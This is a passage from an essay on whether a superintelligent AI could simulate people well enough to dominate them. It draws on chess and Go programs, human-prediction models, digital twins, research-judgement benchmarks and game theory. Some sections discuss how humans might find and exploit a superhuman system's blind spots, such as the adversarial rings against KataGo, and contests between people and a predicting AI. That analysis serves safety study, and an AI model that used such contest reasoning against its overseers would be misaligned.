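Chess programs have trouble with "fortresses" for a different reason. In a fortress, one side may have far more pieces but no way to break through. A person can see that the pawns are locked together, that no piece can get past them, and that the defending king can move back and forth for ever. That argument covers every possible continuation at once. A program that looks 30 moves ahead may rate the position as winning for the side that is still a queen up at the end of the search.

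The physicist Roger Penrose, who defended an argument like Lucas's about minds and machines, devised chess positions that he expected people to understand and computers to misjudge. Zahavy and colleagues tested some of them in *Diversifying AI* (2023) on AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess, Go and shogi entirely by playing itself. In one position, White has only two legal moves, both with the king, and both lead to a draw. AlphaZero's network at first rated White as winning after either move, and the program corrected this only by looking ahead. A version of AlphaZero with less training kept misjudging harder positions.

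When the researchers let AlphaZero start practice games from such positions, it evaluated them more accurately, and its network identified Penrose's position as a draw without looking ahead. So, contrary to what Penrose's argument would suggest, these positions don't require a kind of understanding that machines can't have. AlphaZero had learned little about them from self-play because two strong players would hardly ever reach them.

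Zahavy and colleagues also trained a group of AlphaZero versions to play in different styles. Together, they solved twice as many of the challenging puzzles as AlphaZero alone. Choosing the most suitable version for each opening raised the playing strength by about 50 points on the Elo scale, which measures chess skill. A player with a 50-point advantage should score about 57 per cent against their opponent.

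A superintelligence could use the same method to find some of its own blind spots without simulating any humans, but only if the versions had different blind spots. Several Go programs that different teams built and trained separately all misjudged rings, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the mistake.

### Playing well and predicting people

AlphaGo learned to predict human experts because its designers trained it on the experts' games. A program can become much stronger than people without learning to predict them. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) measured how often different chess programs choose the move a human actually played.

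They took games from Lichess, a free chess website, and sorted them by the players' ratings, from 1100 (below the site's average of about 1500) to 1900 (well above it). They left out the first few moves, which players often know by heart, and moves by players who were nearly out of time. This gave them about half a million test positions at each of nine levels. They tested Stockfish, which at the time judged positions with rules that human experts had written, and Leela Chess Zero, a free program that works like AlphaZero. They also built Maia, which uses the same kind of network as Leela but is trained on human games. Each version learned from 12 million games between players of one level.

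| Program | How it learned or judged positions | Human moves it matched |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Experts' rules and a deep search | 33–41% |
| Leela | Games against itself | 46% at best |
| Maia | Human games | 46–53% |

Maia was the weakest player of the three but the best predictor of human moves. Each version of Maia did best on players at roughly the level it had trained on. Leela and Stockfish couldn't be matched to a skill level in this way. One version of Leela matched about 40 per cent of the moves whether the players were rated 1100 or 1900. Limiting how far Stockfish could look ahead made it play worse, but its mistakes weren't like people's. The strongest version of Stockfish predicted even fairly weak players better than its weaker versions did.

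Looking ahead normally makes a chess program stronger, but even a little of it made Maia 5 to 10 percentage points worse at predicting people's moves. It led Maia towards better moves than people choose. Maia also predicted people's serious mistakes better than Leela did, although every program predicted mistakes less accurately than good moves.

The later program *Maia-2* (2024) replaces the separate versions with a single model for all skill levels. It was also tested on games between players of different strengths.

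Being good at everything else therefore wouldn't automatically give a superintelligence a good model of people. It would have to learn about them from evidence and keep its own better judgement out of its forecasts. That shouldn't be hard for something so capable, since Maia needed only different training data and a few adjustments. But even Maia fails to predict nearly half of human moves. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because two players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position, and Maia, which has hardly any information about the individual player, gives both the same forecast.

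### Winning without a rook

Even a model this rough can be very useful against people. In odds chess, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Ordinary chess programs handle this badly because they choose moves on the assumption that the opponent will always find the best reply. When they start without a rook, every move loses against perfect play, so their calculations give little preference to moves that would confuse a human.

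Suppose a program is a rook down and can choose between two moves. A quiet move gives it a 3 per cent chance of winning, whatever the opponent does. A trap gives it a 1 per cent chance if the opponent finds the right reply and 60 per cent otherwise. A program designed to play against perfect replies chooses the quiet move. But if people find the right reply only 70 per cent of the time, the trap wins 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 60, or about 19 per cent of the time.

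Volunteers have built versions of Leela that play for such chances. Kolby McGowan, who produces some of the training games, explained the method in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a thread on a chess-programming forum. One network plays with pieces missing against another that imitates humans, and the two never swap colours. Training on these games makes Leela's evaluations reflect strong odds play from one side and human play from the other. McGowan's group now uses at least 400,000 games per training run.

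*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports an unofficial match in which an early version of the fine-tuned network played grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, starting each game without one of its knights. The network won 14 games, drew two and lost two. Komodo Dragon, a strong program not trained for odds games, had won three games, drawn eight and lost ten in its matches against grandmasters at the same handicap.

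The Leela project then tested a larger handicap in slower games. In November 2025, 17 strong players at a chess club in Jerusalem played for prize money against Leela, which was missing one of its rooks. The humans started with 90 minutes each, while Leela moved much faster and played up to 12 games at once on a single graphics processor. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Leela won 18 of the 31 games, drew eight and lost five.

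Leela made the positions so complicated that the humans eventually overlooked something, though they could usually have found the refutation with enough time. The five who won simplified the game until the extra rook decided it, and each scored at least 97 per cent on the website's measure of accuracy. In fast games, where people make more mistakes, the same version won 39, drew 11 and lost nine against grandmasters from the world's top 50.

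These programs don't predict individual opponents very well. Leela's training leads it to play as if every opponent could score about half the points at that handicap, so if the opening goes badly, it will often allow a draw against a player it would probably have beaten. It can still compete with an International Master (the title just below grandmaster) after starting without a rook, because most people make similar mistakes. A superintelligence that had never studied a particular person could have a similar advantage, and that person would need to play with unusual care to keep a lead.

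### Would a more general system notice?

All of these programs are narrow, so it's fair to doubt how much we can learn from them about a superintelligence. A DeepMind engineer called AlphaGo "a very, very simple program", and Dean, who teaches the methods behind it at Cornell University, agrees. Playing games doesn't change KataGo's network, so it can lose a thousand games to the same ring without working out what they have in common. It also can't read about its weakness or take advice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

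In Go, a general system could easily repair this weakness. Whether a ring can be captured depends largely on how many empty points lie next to it, and a short conventional program can count those. A system that understood why it had lost could write that program and use it whenever a large group's safety looked doubtful. People do roughly this when they tell a beginner to watch out for rings. KataGo's losses are therefore almost no evidence that a superintelligence would keep falling for such a simple trick.

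The evidence is better on whether a system can find its mistakes by thinking harder. Wang and colleagues compare KataGo's look-ahead to self-reflection, because the program considers many alternatives and revises its initial evaluation. Looking ahead made KataGo harder to beat, but it could still be beaten when it searched ten million positions per move. The look-ahead relies on the network to judge the positions it reaches, so if the network misjudges a doomed ring of stones as safe, the program repeats the error millions of times. A general system could have a similar problem if it checked its conclusions with the same faulty judgement that had produced them. It would need a different kind of check, such as counting the empty points next to the ring in Go, and some reason to use it.

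People, rather than a narrow program, designed the repairs to KataGo. They knew exactly what was wrong, had all the game records and could reflect as much as they liked, but they still didn't manage to remove the weakness by retraining the network. They were limited by their methods, and a superintelligence might have better ones. But a system can know it has a weakness without having a way to remove it, especially if the weakness is in a network that it doesn't understand either.

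Go also seems like a favourable setting for building a program without exploitable weaknesses. The rules are simple, the opponent can only place a stone or pass, and the programs practise against an opponent that is trying to beat them. Tseng and colleagues argue that if strongly superhuman programs aren't secure in Go, security will be harder to achieve in the open world. But KataGo was in one respect a much easier target than a superintelligence would be, because its attackers could play against a frozen copy for as long as they liked, and the copy never learned from the games or concealed anything. The developers of a dangerous system might have such a copy, but its other opponents probably wouldn't.

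Without a copy to practise on, people would have to find the weakness during the contest, as Lee did. A system that can learn from its losses would probably lose that way only once or twice. Whether one or two wins are enough depends on what is at stake the first time. AlphaGo's estimate of its chances became realistic at move 87, too late to save the game.

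## How well do current AI models simulate people, and what do they still miss?

KataGo learned only from Go, whereas language models learn mostly from human writing, which brings them much closer to the simulator of people that the dominance argument requires. In the first stage of training, a model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model to improve its predictions. People wrote nearly all of that text, so it might seem that the model could at best become about as clever as the cleverest writers.

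### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argued that the task has no such ceiling. He suggests that the internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Whoever made the list could multiply 7,919 by 6,841 to get 54,173,879, which takes a minute or two with a pencil. A model reading the line from left to right sees the product first, so it has to find the primes to predict the rest. That is much harder, and for long enough numbers it is far beyond any human.

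Ordinary writing contains milder versions of this. Suppose an invoice from Rosa, the plumber, reads "Pipes knocking at night, caused by neighbour's washing machine." Rosa found the cause by standing in the flat and asking a question, but a model that predicts "washing machine" from the rest of the line has to infer the cause without having heard the pipes.

Yudkowsky also thought that a good predictor of people needn't think like a person. Someone can predict how a piece of flint will split without having a mind that works like flint. Since predicting text is a different task from being human, he would be surprised if the models did it by thinking as humans do. If he is right, training pushes a language model towards predicting people very well without making it anything like an emulation of them.

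Readers of the essay objected that the task of being human isn't capped at human ability either. People also have to predict a world more complicated than they are, and evolution has left them far from perfect at it. So the difficulty of a task shows how much room there is to improve, but not how far a model will get. A model could keep improving on more common kinds of text without ever learning to factor large numbers. Even a perfect predictor wouldn't always display its full ability, since it would complete the first half of a mediocre essay with a mediocre second half.

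### Learning chess from weak players

In chess, a model has surpassed the people it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a small network, similar to a language model, to predict the next move in written records of games between players below a certain rating. A network trained only on games by players rated no higher than 1000 played at roughly 1500.

The improvement came from how the program chose its moves. A network predicts the probability p that a person would play each move, and the program plays that move with a probability proportional to p^(1/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the program plays each move as often as the network predicts people would. Lower temperatures bring it closer to always playing the most popular move.

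Say 40 per cent of weak players find the good move in some position, and the rest divide equally between three different blunders.

| Temperature | Chance of the good move | Chance of each blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.1% |

A typical player gets ten such positions in a row right about once in 10,000 attempts. At a temperature of 0.1, the program does so 97 per cent of the time. It works like a vote among the players, which is more accurate than any single player because their mistakes differ.

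If most players make the same mistake, a low temperature makes the program repeat it nearly every time. Zhang and colleagues also trained a network on games by players rated up to 1500, and it did not play better than they did, perhaps because those games were less varied.

A low temperature also gets rid of unusual ideas. If 1 per cent of people give a clever answer and the other 99 per cent give the standard one, a model at a temperature of 0.1 will produce the clever answer about once in 10²⁰ tries. So the setting that lets a model outperform everyone it learned from also stops it from producing ideas that only a few of them would have had. Yudkowsky made a similar point about the overseer whose warnings are so rare that a warning is never the best guess of what the overseer will say.

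*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform its sources. The first is voting, or "skill denoising". In skill selection, the model relies on different people for different subjects, so it can be as good as Rosa on pipes and as good as an electrician on wiring. In skill generalisation, it does something none of its sources could do, for instance by combining facts that no single person knew. Abreu and colleagues study all three with simulated experts who each know part of a network of facts, and find that variety in the training data helps.

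### Predicting choices in psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built Centaur, a model for predicting what people do. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model made by Meta, on written records of 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people had made over ten million choices. Judged by the probability it gave to the choices of people it hadn't seen, Centaur predicted them better than models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. It could also predict choices in experiments with a new cover story or a changed structure.

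Binz and colleagues consider Centaur a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticises the inference that a model which matches people's behaviour also shares the mechanisms behind it. Predicting what somebody will choose doesn't in itself require sharing those mechanisms. But they matter in new situations, because a model that reproduced past choices through different mechanisms may not predict new ones correctly.

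Centaur's task is also far easier than producing a person's ideas. Participants in an experiment usually pick from a few options the experimenter has listed, and a model trained only to predict these choices could do so very well without being able to produce any ideas about, say, washing machines.

### Simulating one particular person

In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave each transcript to a language model, and had the model answer surveys as that person would. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers also had the participants answer the same questions twice, two weeks apart. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, the models matched people's answers 85 per cent as often as the people matched their own earlier answers. Models given only basic facts such as age and sex scored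 about 70 per cent on the same measure.

Researchers now call such models "digital twins". *Twin-2K-500* (2025) provides data for building them, drawn from more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions. On questions held back for testing, these twins matched the people's answers about 72 per cent of the time, which is 87 or 88 per cent of the rate at which the people repeated their own answers.

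*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a harder test of the same twins. The researchers invited the original participants back for 19 new studies, with new questions and materials, and compared each person with their own twin on 164 outcomes. The correlation averaged about 0.2, which means the twins' answers accounted for only about 4 per cent (0.2 squared) of the differences between people.

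Twins can be highly accurate while capturing almost nothing specific to the people they simulate. If 80 per cent of people say they would hand in a lost wallet, twins that all answer yes are right 80 per cent of the time, but their answers don't show who would keep it. In the 19 studies, detailed personal information helped the twins rank people relative to one another but did little to improve predictions of their exact answers.

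Accurate predictions about a group can hide poor predictions about its members. Suppose 60 people in a group of 100 vote for a new bridge. A model that predicts 60 votes but assigns them to people at random gets the total exactly right. But it has only a 52 per cent chance of being right about any one person (0.6² + 0.4²), slightly better than the 50 per cent expected from a coin flip.

The twins have had some trouble even with group-level results. *Twin-2K-500* says they generally reproduced average effects in experiments well, whereas *Funhouse Mirrors* says that twins in earlier work reproduced only about half of the effects. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did.

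*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested newer digital twins on personality questionnaires and classic reasoning problems. The twins matched whole populations well but matched individuals' answers to particular questions less well, and they showed fewer of the usual human biases. Similarly, most chess programs other than Maia predict better moves than people actually make.

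A manipulator who wants to move a million voters by a few percentage points mainly needs to predict how the group will respond. The dominance argument requires much more, since the simulation must also predict the one person with the unusual idea. Today's digital twins are weakest at capturing what sets a person apart, including most of what could lead someone to an idea that others don't have.

### Do different models have the same ideas?

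Running several models might make up for the blind spots of each, but only if their ideas differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested dozens of language models on open-ended requests and reported that each model repeated itself and that models from different companies gave much the same answers. In its best-known example, the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, and the replies supposedly formed two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

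Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reexamined these results and found no such pair of clusters. They also objected to the use of replies to unrelated requests as the baseline, which made the models look so similar. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, whoever writes them. With a fairer comparison, much of the effect disappeared but some remained. They could reliably make the replies more varied just by changing the prompt, and they left open whether the hivemind is real.

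The evidence is stronger for research ideas, where the models' ideas can be compared with human ones. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) gave language models the earlier work that human papers had built on and asked for a new motivation and method. The models' ideas covered a substantially narrower range than those in the human papers.

For a larger comparison in *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models write over 90,000 research proposals based on the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025. They then checked how many of the ideas in papers published in 2026 also appeared in the proposals. Different researchers also have overlapping ideas, so the team used the overlap among the 2026 papers as the human level. The proposals reached 18 per cent of that level.

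The models matched human papers on the problem much more often than on the solution. When assigned a topic, Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model from 2025, came up with the same problem as 10 per cent of the human papers on machine learning systems, but the same approach as less than 1 per cent. People also agree on problems more often than on approaches (28 per cent against 4 per cent in this area).

Zhong and colleagues enlarged some sets of proposals by up to 17 times, but the overlap with human papers rose only slightly before levelling off. If every proposal had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a certain idea, a set of 300 would include it 26 per cent of the time and a set of 5,100 would include it 99 per cent of the time. For many of the human ideas, the models' chance of producing them was probably close to zero. This matters for any plan to find rare ideas by running enough simulations,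 because more attempts from the same model would do little to find ideas like these.

Zhong and colleagues examined whether AI proposals that resemble no human paper could be good ideas that people have overlooked. They asked 11 reviewers to score 192 proposals and papers without telling them which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the reviewers gave the human papers an average of 71 for expected success and the AI proposals 50. The proposals with no human counterpart scored lowest, at 47, which suggests that most were weaker ideas rather than opportunities the human researchers had missed.

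These results probably underestimate the best models of late 2026, because Zhong and colleagues tested mostly small or inexpensive ones. Researchers writing the 2026 papers had also seen several months of new work that the models hadn't, so some of the gap reflects missing data. A model can also resemble people without having good ideas. Llama 4 Scout's ideas overlapped most with human ideas, but the reviewers rated its proposals lowest.

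### Judging which research is worth doing

A system that simulated many researchers would still need to recognise their best suggestions. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a similar ability in *TASTE* by showing models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asking which one experienced researchers preferred. To make the answer key reliable, they let the researchers discuss their disagreements before giving final scores, and used only judgements the researchers felt strongly confident about, which left 92 pairs.

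Human researchers agree with the answer key an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with it 60 per cent of the time when it could think at length and 48 per cent at a low-effort setting. No other model did clearly better than chance.

With only 92 pairs, someone tossing a coin would score 60 per cent or more about one time in 25, so even Fable 5's result is weak evidence of any ability. The gap between that result and 77 per cent is harder to dismiss. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that both sides had too little chance to think, since the researchers seemed to have spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little and couldn't search the web. More time might well help the models, but it might also help the researchers.

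METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found a similar weakness. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### A proof that two people improved

In mathematics, the models of 2026 have found things that people missed for decades. One example concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps, and computer scientists widely assumed that no method could reduce the exponent below 2. They made a similar assumption, with an exponent of 3, about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Many other results about what computers can't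 do quickly depended on these two assumptions.

An unreleased Anthropic model disproved the 3SUM and APSP conjectures. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) then simplified and strengthened the proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The published exponents are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1 per cent smaller than n², so the interest is almost entirely theoretical.

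The model and the specialists each outthought the other at some point. The model found a result that the specialists had not, including the two who wrote the paper. Those two then saw how to use the model's proof to get a simpler argument and a better result. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared the same month, so the argument could be simplified further.

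The two authors started with a finished proof, which the model didn't have when it began. Improving a proof is usually easier than finding one, and the model might have been able to make the same improvements but didn't because nobody asked it to try. The reason doesn't matter to a computer scientist who just wants a better theorem. But relying on such an oversight would be risky, because the model might correct it as soon as somebody asked.

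### Where models do better than experts

Models are not bad at every kind of research judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well they choose experiments on eight open-ended machine learning problems, such as selecting the data for training a language model. A model or a human expert decided which experiments to run, and the same coding program carried them out in both cases, with up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. Twenty-four experts took part, at least two on each problem, and the study compared the models with the best human attempt at each.

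The main measure was computing time. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the model reaches it in 20, the model gets a 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. GPT-4, from 2023, got 0.03. Since December 2025, this ratio has doubled about every three months for the best models. Their final scores have doubled about every 15 months throughout, so the recent acceleration is in how quickly models reach a good result.

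Training the same system twice gives slightly different scores because of random variation, which the models tended to overlook. The strongest human contestants measured this variation at the start and ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was just random variation.

This creates errors whose direction people can predict. Suppose random variation has a standard deviation of one point and a model tries 20 changes, none of which makes any difference. The best of the 20 will look like an improvement of about 1.9 points on average. An expert who knows that the model doesn't repeat its experiments can expect its small improvements to be exaggerated, without knowing anything else about them. On this kind of question, the model isn't epistemically efficient relative to the expert, although it may be much better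 at the task as a whole. The weakness looks easy to correct, since the model only has to run the experiment again.

Neither the models nor the people were very inventive. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify the submissions, and it found none with a component new to the literature. About 8 per cent of the human submissions changed the structure of an existing method, and most of the others combined known methods. People may be more original over months or years, but they didn't show it in 40 hours of experiments.

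All eight problems gave quick and reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the two models they tested became about half as efficient. No experts tried that version, so it isn't clear whether people would have lost less efficiency.

Models also do well in METR's comparison with skilled humans. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. For the best public models, this time was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours, on tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually equalled or beat the people who tried them.

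Some gaps have closed within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar computer games whose rules the player has to work out. R&D World reported that when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it, people could solve every game, while the best model scored 0.5 per cent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports that GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9 per cent and needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of the levels.

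The same model scored 62.7 per cent in ARC Prize's standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it had chosen to keep. The higher score came from a setup that preserved its earlier reasoning. Someone who had tested it only in the standard setup would have found many games that it apparently couldn't solve, but it could have solved most of them with its earlier reasoning preserved.

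### Has better simulation meant fewer misses?

| Task | Earlier result | Latest result | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3) | 0.5% | 99.9%, or 62.7% in the standard setup | Could solve every game |
| Efficiency at choosing experiments (TasteVal) | 0.03 in 2023 | 2.3 in 2026 | 1 for the best expert |
| Judging safety proposals (TASTE) | No earlier test | 60% for the best model in August 2026 | 77% |

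The gaps are closing fastest where a computer can check the answer, because developers can then reward a model automatically for each success. They can't easily do this for judgements that take years to confirm or that experts dispute, so the questions on which people still do better are likely to be among these. But people are often poor at such judgements too, as the record of parole officers suggests, so their lead may not be very useful.

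Little of this progress seems to have come from simulating people better. ARC Prize noticed GPT-6 Astra turning each game into a compact set of logical rules, which it could do without knowing how a human would play. A proof can be correct without resembling anything a mathematician would have written. In *IdeaTaste*, the two models trained before 2026 reached about 26 per cent of the human level on ideas, and the four newer ones reached 14 per cent. With only six models, the difference could be a coincidence, but it doesn't suggest that more capable models reproduce people's ideas better.

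Nobody seems to have measured both abilities across the same series of models, so it remains possible that better simulation would have helped. TASTE gives some reason to think so, because it is partly a test of simulation. Its answer key records what particular researchers preferred, so a model that simulated them well would score about as highly as they do, even if it had no opinions of its own about safety research. The low scores therefore show that current models can't simulate experts closely enough to reproduce their judgement.

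The dominance argument concerns a system that can simulate people almost completely, and none of today's models comes close. This limits what we can learn about the argument from their mistakes, which are compatible with it. Their successes are compatible with it too, since the model that solved 3SUM didn't need to know what any human would have tried.

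## Can a person gain an advantage over a system that predicts them?

Even a system that could simulate people almost completely wouldn't beat them at every game. A careful person could still draw at tic-tac-toe. Checkers also ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, as Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved in 2007, but few people could play it that well without a computer.

A good move in these games is still good when the opponent expects it. In other contests, a move works only if it surprises the opponent, and a perfect predictor seems bound to win those.

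### Following a coin

In matching pennies, Rosa the plumber and a system each put down a coin at the same moment. The system wins the round if both coins show the same side, and Rosa wins if they differ. Against a perfect predictor, she loses every round. If the system predicts only 60 per cent of her unaided choices, it wins 60 per cent of the rounds, and at £1 a round she loses about £20 every hundred rounds.

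Rosa can prevent this by letting a quantum device choose for her. The device might fire single photons at a half-silvered mirror, showing heads if the photon goes through and tails if it bounces off. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, nothing beforehand determines which it will do. A perfect reading of Rosa's brain then reveals only that she will copy the device. If the system plays heads with probability q, the coins match with probability 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q), which is 0.5 whatever q is.

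The device has to be unpredictable as well as fair. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors at random. An opponent gains nothing from knowing that the robot plays each move a third of the time, but can win every game by predicting its random number generator. Ordinary software often produces "random" numbers by applying a formula to a starting value, so Rosa would be unwise to use her phone.

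She also has to follow the device every time. After five heads in a row she may feel that tails is due, and if she overrules the device whenever she feels that way, she creates a pattern the system can predict. If she follows the device in 90 rounds out of 100 and the system predicts her perfectly in the other ten, the system wins about 55 rounds.

The coin gets Rosa only a draw. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) proves a more general result for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Giving one player the power to simulate the other never leaves the simulated player better off than if both had played sensibly without simulation. Randomising well can at best get Rosa the result she would have had without being simulated.

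Choosing at random helps a lot in some games. If Rosa picks a number from one to ten at random, a system that has to guess it will be right only 10 per cent of the time. But she can randomise only among options she has already thought of, and they all need to be reasonably good. A coin toss can hide which of two escape routes she will take, but she shouldn't toss if one of them ends at a cliff.

### A proof that a superhuman AI can't exist

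In *Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022), the economist Mehmet Ismail proves that, under three assumptions, a superhuman AI is impossible because there is always a game in which a person does better than the AI.

His theorem covers games in which two players take turns and can see every move, as in chess, but where both may gain or lose together. The human and the AI play each game in both roles, as chess players swap colours. To count as superhuman, the AI must outscore the human in at least one game and never be outscored in any. It must also never play in a way that experts would judge below average among human players. The assumptions are about the human:

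1. *Access*: she can read and copy the AI's source code, and so knows its strategy throughout the game.
2. *Rationality*: she chooses whatever gets her the highest payoff against that strategy.
3. *Freedom of the mind*: nobody else has access to her brain, and the AI can't run a copy of it to predict her decisions.

The proof uses the centipede game, in which the players take turns deciding whether to stop or let a pot of money grow. Suppose there are ten turns. On turn k, the player to move can stop, taking £(k + 1) and leaving the other £(k − 1). If nobody stops, the player who had the last turn gets £10 and the other gets £12.

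On turn 10, stopping pays £11 and continuing pays £10, so a player who wants the most money stops. The other player can foresee this and should stop on turn 9, for £10 instead of £9. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so the first player stops immediately with £2 and the second gets nothing. In experiments with long games of this kind, however, people nearly always let the pot grow for a while and earn much more.

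An AI that stopped on turn 1 would therefore be a below-average player, so a superhuman AI has to continue at least some of the time. But the human has read its code, so she can stop one turn before it does. If the AI moves second and plans to stop on turn 8, she stops on turn 7, taking £8 and leaving it £6. If it moves first and plans to stop on turn 7, she stops on turn 6, taking £7 and leaving it £5. Over the two games she wins by £15 to £11. The AI can't anticipate this, because the third assumption prevents it from predicting her. It is therefore either below average or outscored, so it isn't superhuman.

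Ismail acknowledges that the theorem fails without the third assumption. An AI that could predict exactly what the human would choose could respond to that choice, and might outperform her in every game. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the kind of system at issue here. Its proof resembles the dominance argument with the roles reversed, since the human wins by predicting an AI that can't predict her. If each could predict the other, Ismail thinks one of them might outguess the other, depending perhaps on the AI's computing power. Scriven's contrary person had the same difficulty with a secret prediction.

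He recommends banning AI systems from access to human brains, but this would only partly protect the third assumption, because a system might predict Rosa well enough from what she has said and done. The first assumption is also hard to meet. Someone with a copy of a large neural network may still have to run it, perhaps millions of times, to find out what it will do, as KataGo's attackers did.

The AI might not mind losing in this way either. It made £11 to her £15, but if it had always stopped at the first opportunity, it would have made only £2 over the two games against her. If it wanted money and didn't care about beating her, it would choose the £11, even though she made more.

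### Chicken

Rosa can do better than a draw in some games even if the system predicts her perfectly, and in these games its predictions give her the advantage. In Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each cell of the table lists Rosa's payoff first and the system's second.

| | System swerves | System goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Rosa swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
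| **Rosa goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose Rosa is certain to go straight, and the system knows it. Swerving gives the system 1 and crashing gives it 0, so it does best to swerve, and Rosa gets 4. The system doesn't need to be certain. If it thinks she will go straight with probability q, swerving is worth 3 − 2q to it and going straight is worth 4 − 4q, so swerving is better whenever q is more than a half.

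A bad predictor would be more dangerous to her. An opponent who wrongly thought she was only 20 per cent likely to go straight would go straight too, and they would crash.

Rosa can see the opportunity even if she isn't naturally stubborn. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post about a game that a commenter recognised as a form of Chicken, sets out the reasoning. If she swerves, the system will have predicted it and will go straight. If she goes straight, the system will have predicted that and will swerve, so she should go straight.

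The political scientist Steven Brams used the term "paradox of omniscience" for games in which a player's omniscience leaves that player with an inferior outcome and gives the opponent the best one, provided the opponent knows about it. Of the 78 essentially different games in which two players have two options each and can rank the four outcomes without ties, Brams (1983), in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, identifies six with this paradox, including Chicken. The paradox is uncommon among these simple games, but Chicken is a fair model of many standoffs.

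Rosa hasn't outthought the system in the sense of having an idea it lacks, since a runaway lorry with a jammed steering wheel would also make it swerve. She can't bluff either, because the system can simulate what she would do if it kept coming. If she would lose her nerve at the last second, it can safely go straight. She could make herself unable to swerve by throwing her steering wheel out of the window, but a system that predicted this could let down her tyres the night before or avoid the game altogether.

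### When being able to predict is a disadvantage

In Chicken, it's hard to say how the system would have done without its predictions, because that depends on what each driver would have expected the other to do. Kovařík and colleagues give a clearer example, in which the ability to simulate can make the simulator worse off. Rosa chooses left or right, and the system chooses up or down. Her payoff is again the first number.

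| | System plays up | System plays down |
|---|---|---|
| **Rosa plays left** | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Rosa plays right** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the system can't predict Rosa, she should play left, which gives her one point more than right whatever the system does. The system can work this out and plays down, so it gets 2 and she gets 1. Suppose instead that it can predict her, and she knows this. If she plays right, the system's best response is up, which gives her 2 and the system only 1. The system would have done better if it had been unable to predict her, or if it could have convinced her that it wouldn't.

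The old outcome is still possible when simulation is free, since the system might always play down and Rosa might expect that. If the system gets even a small benefit from simulating her, it will always simulate her, and the old outcome is no longer possible.

In another of their examples, the ability to predict hurts both sides. Two people could start a profitable business, but one would have to protect the takings with a four-letter password. If her partner can simulate her choosing the password, he can steal the money. She expects this and refuses to go into business with him, so neither makes anything. If she draws the letters at random by a method he can't predict, he has one chance in 456,976 of guessing them and would almost certainly go to prison if he tried. Both are then better off than if he could predict the password.

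### The race to commit

In Chicken, the system can counter Rosa by committing itself to going straight whatever it predicts she will do. If she learns of this before she has committed herself, she will get 1 by swerving and 0 by going straight, so she swerves. The system then gets 4, and being able to predict her no longer hurts it.

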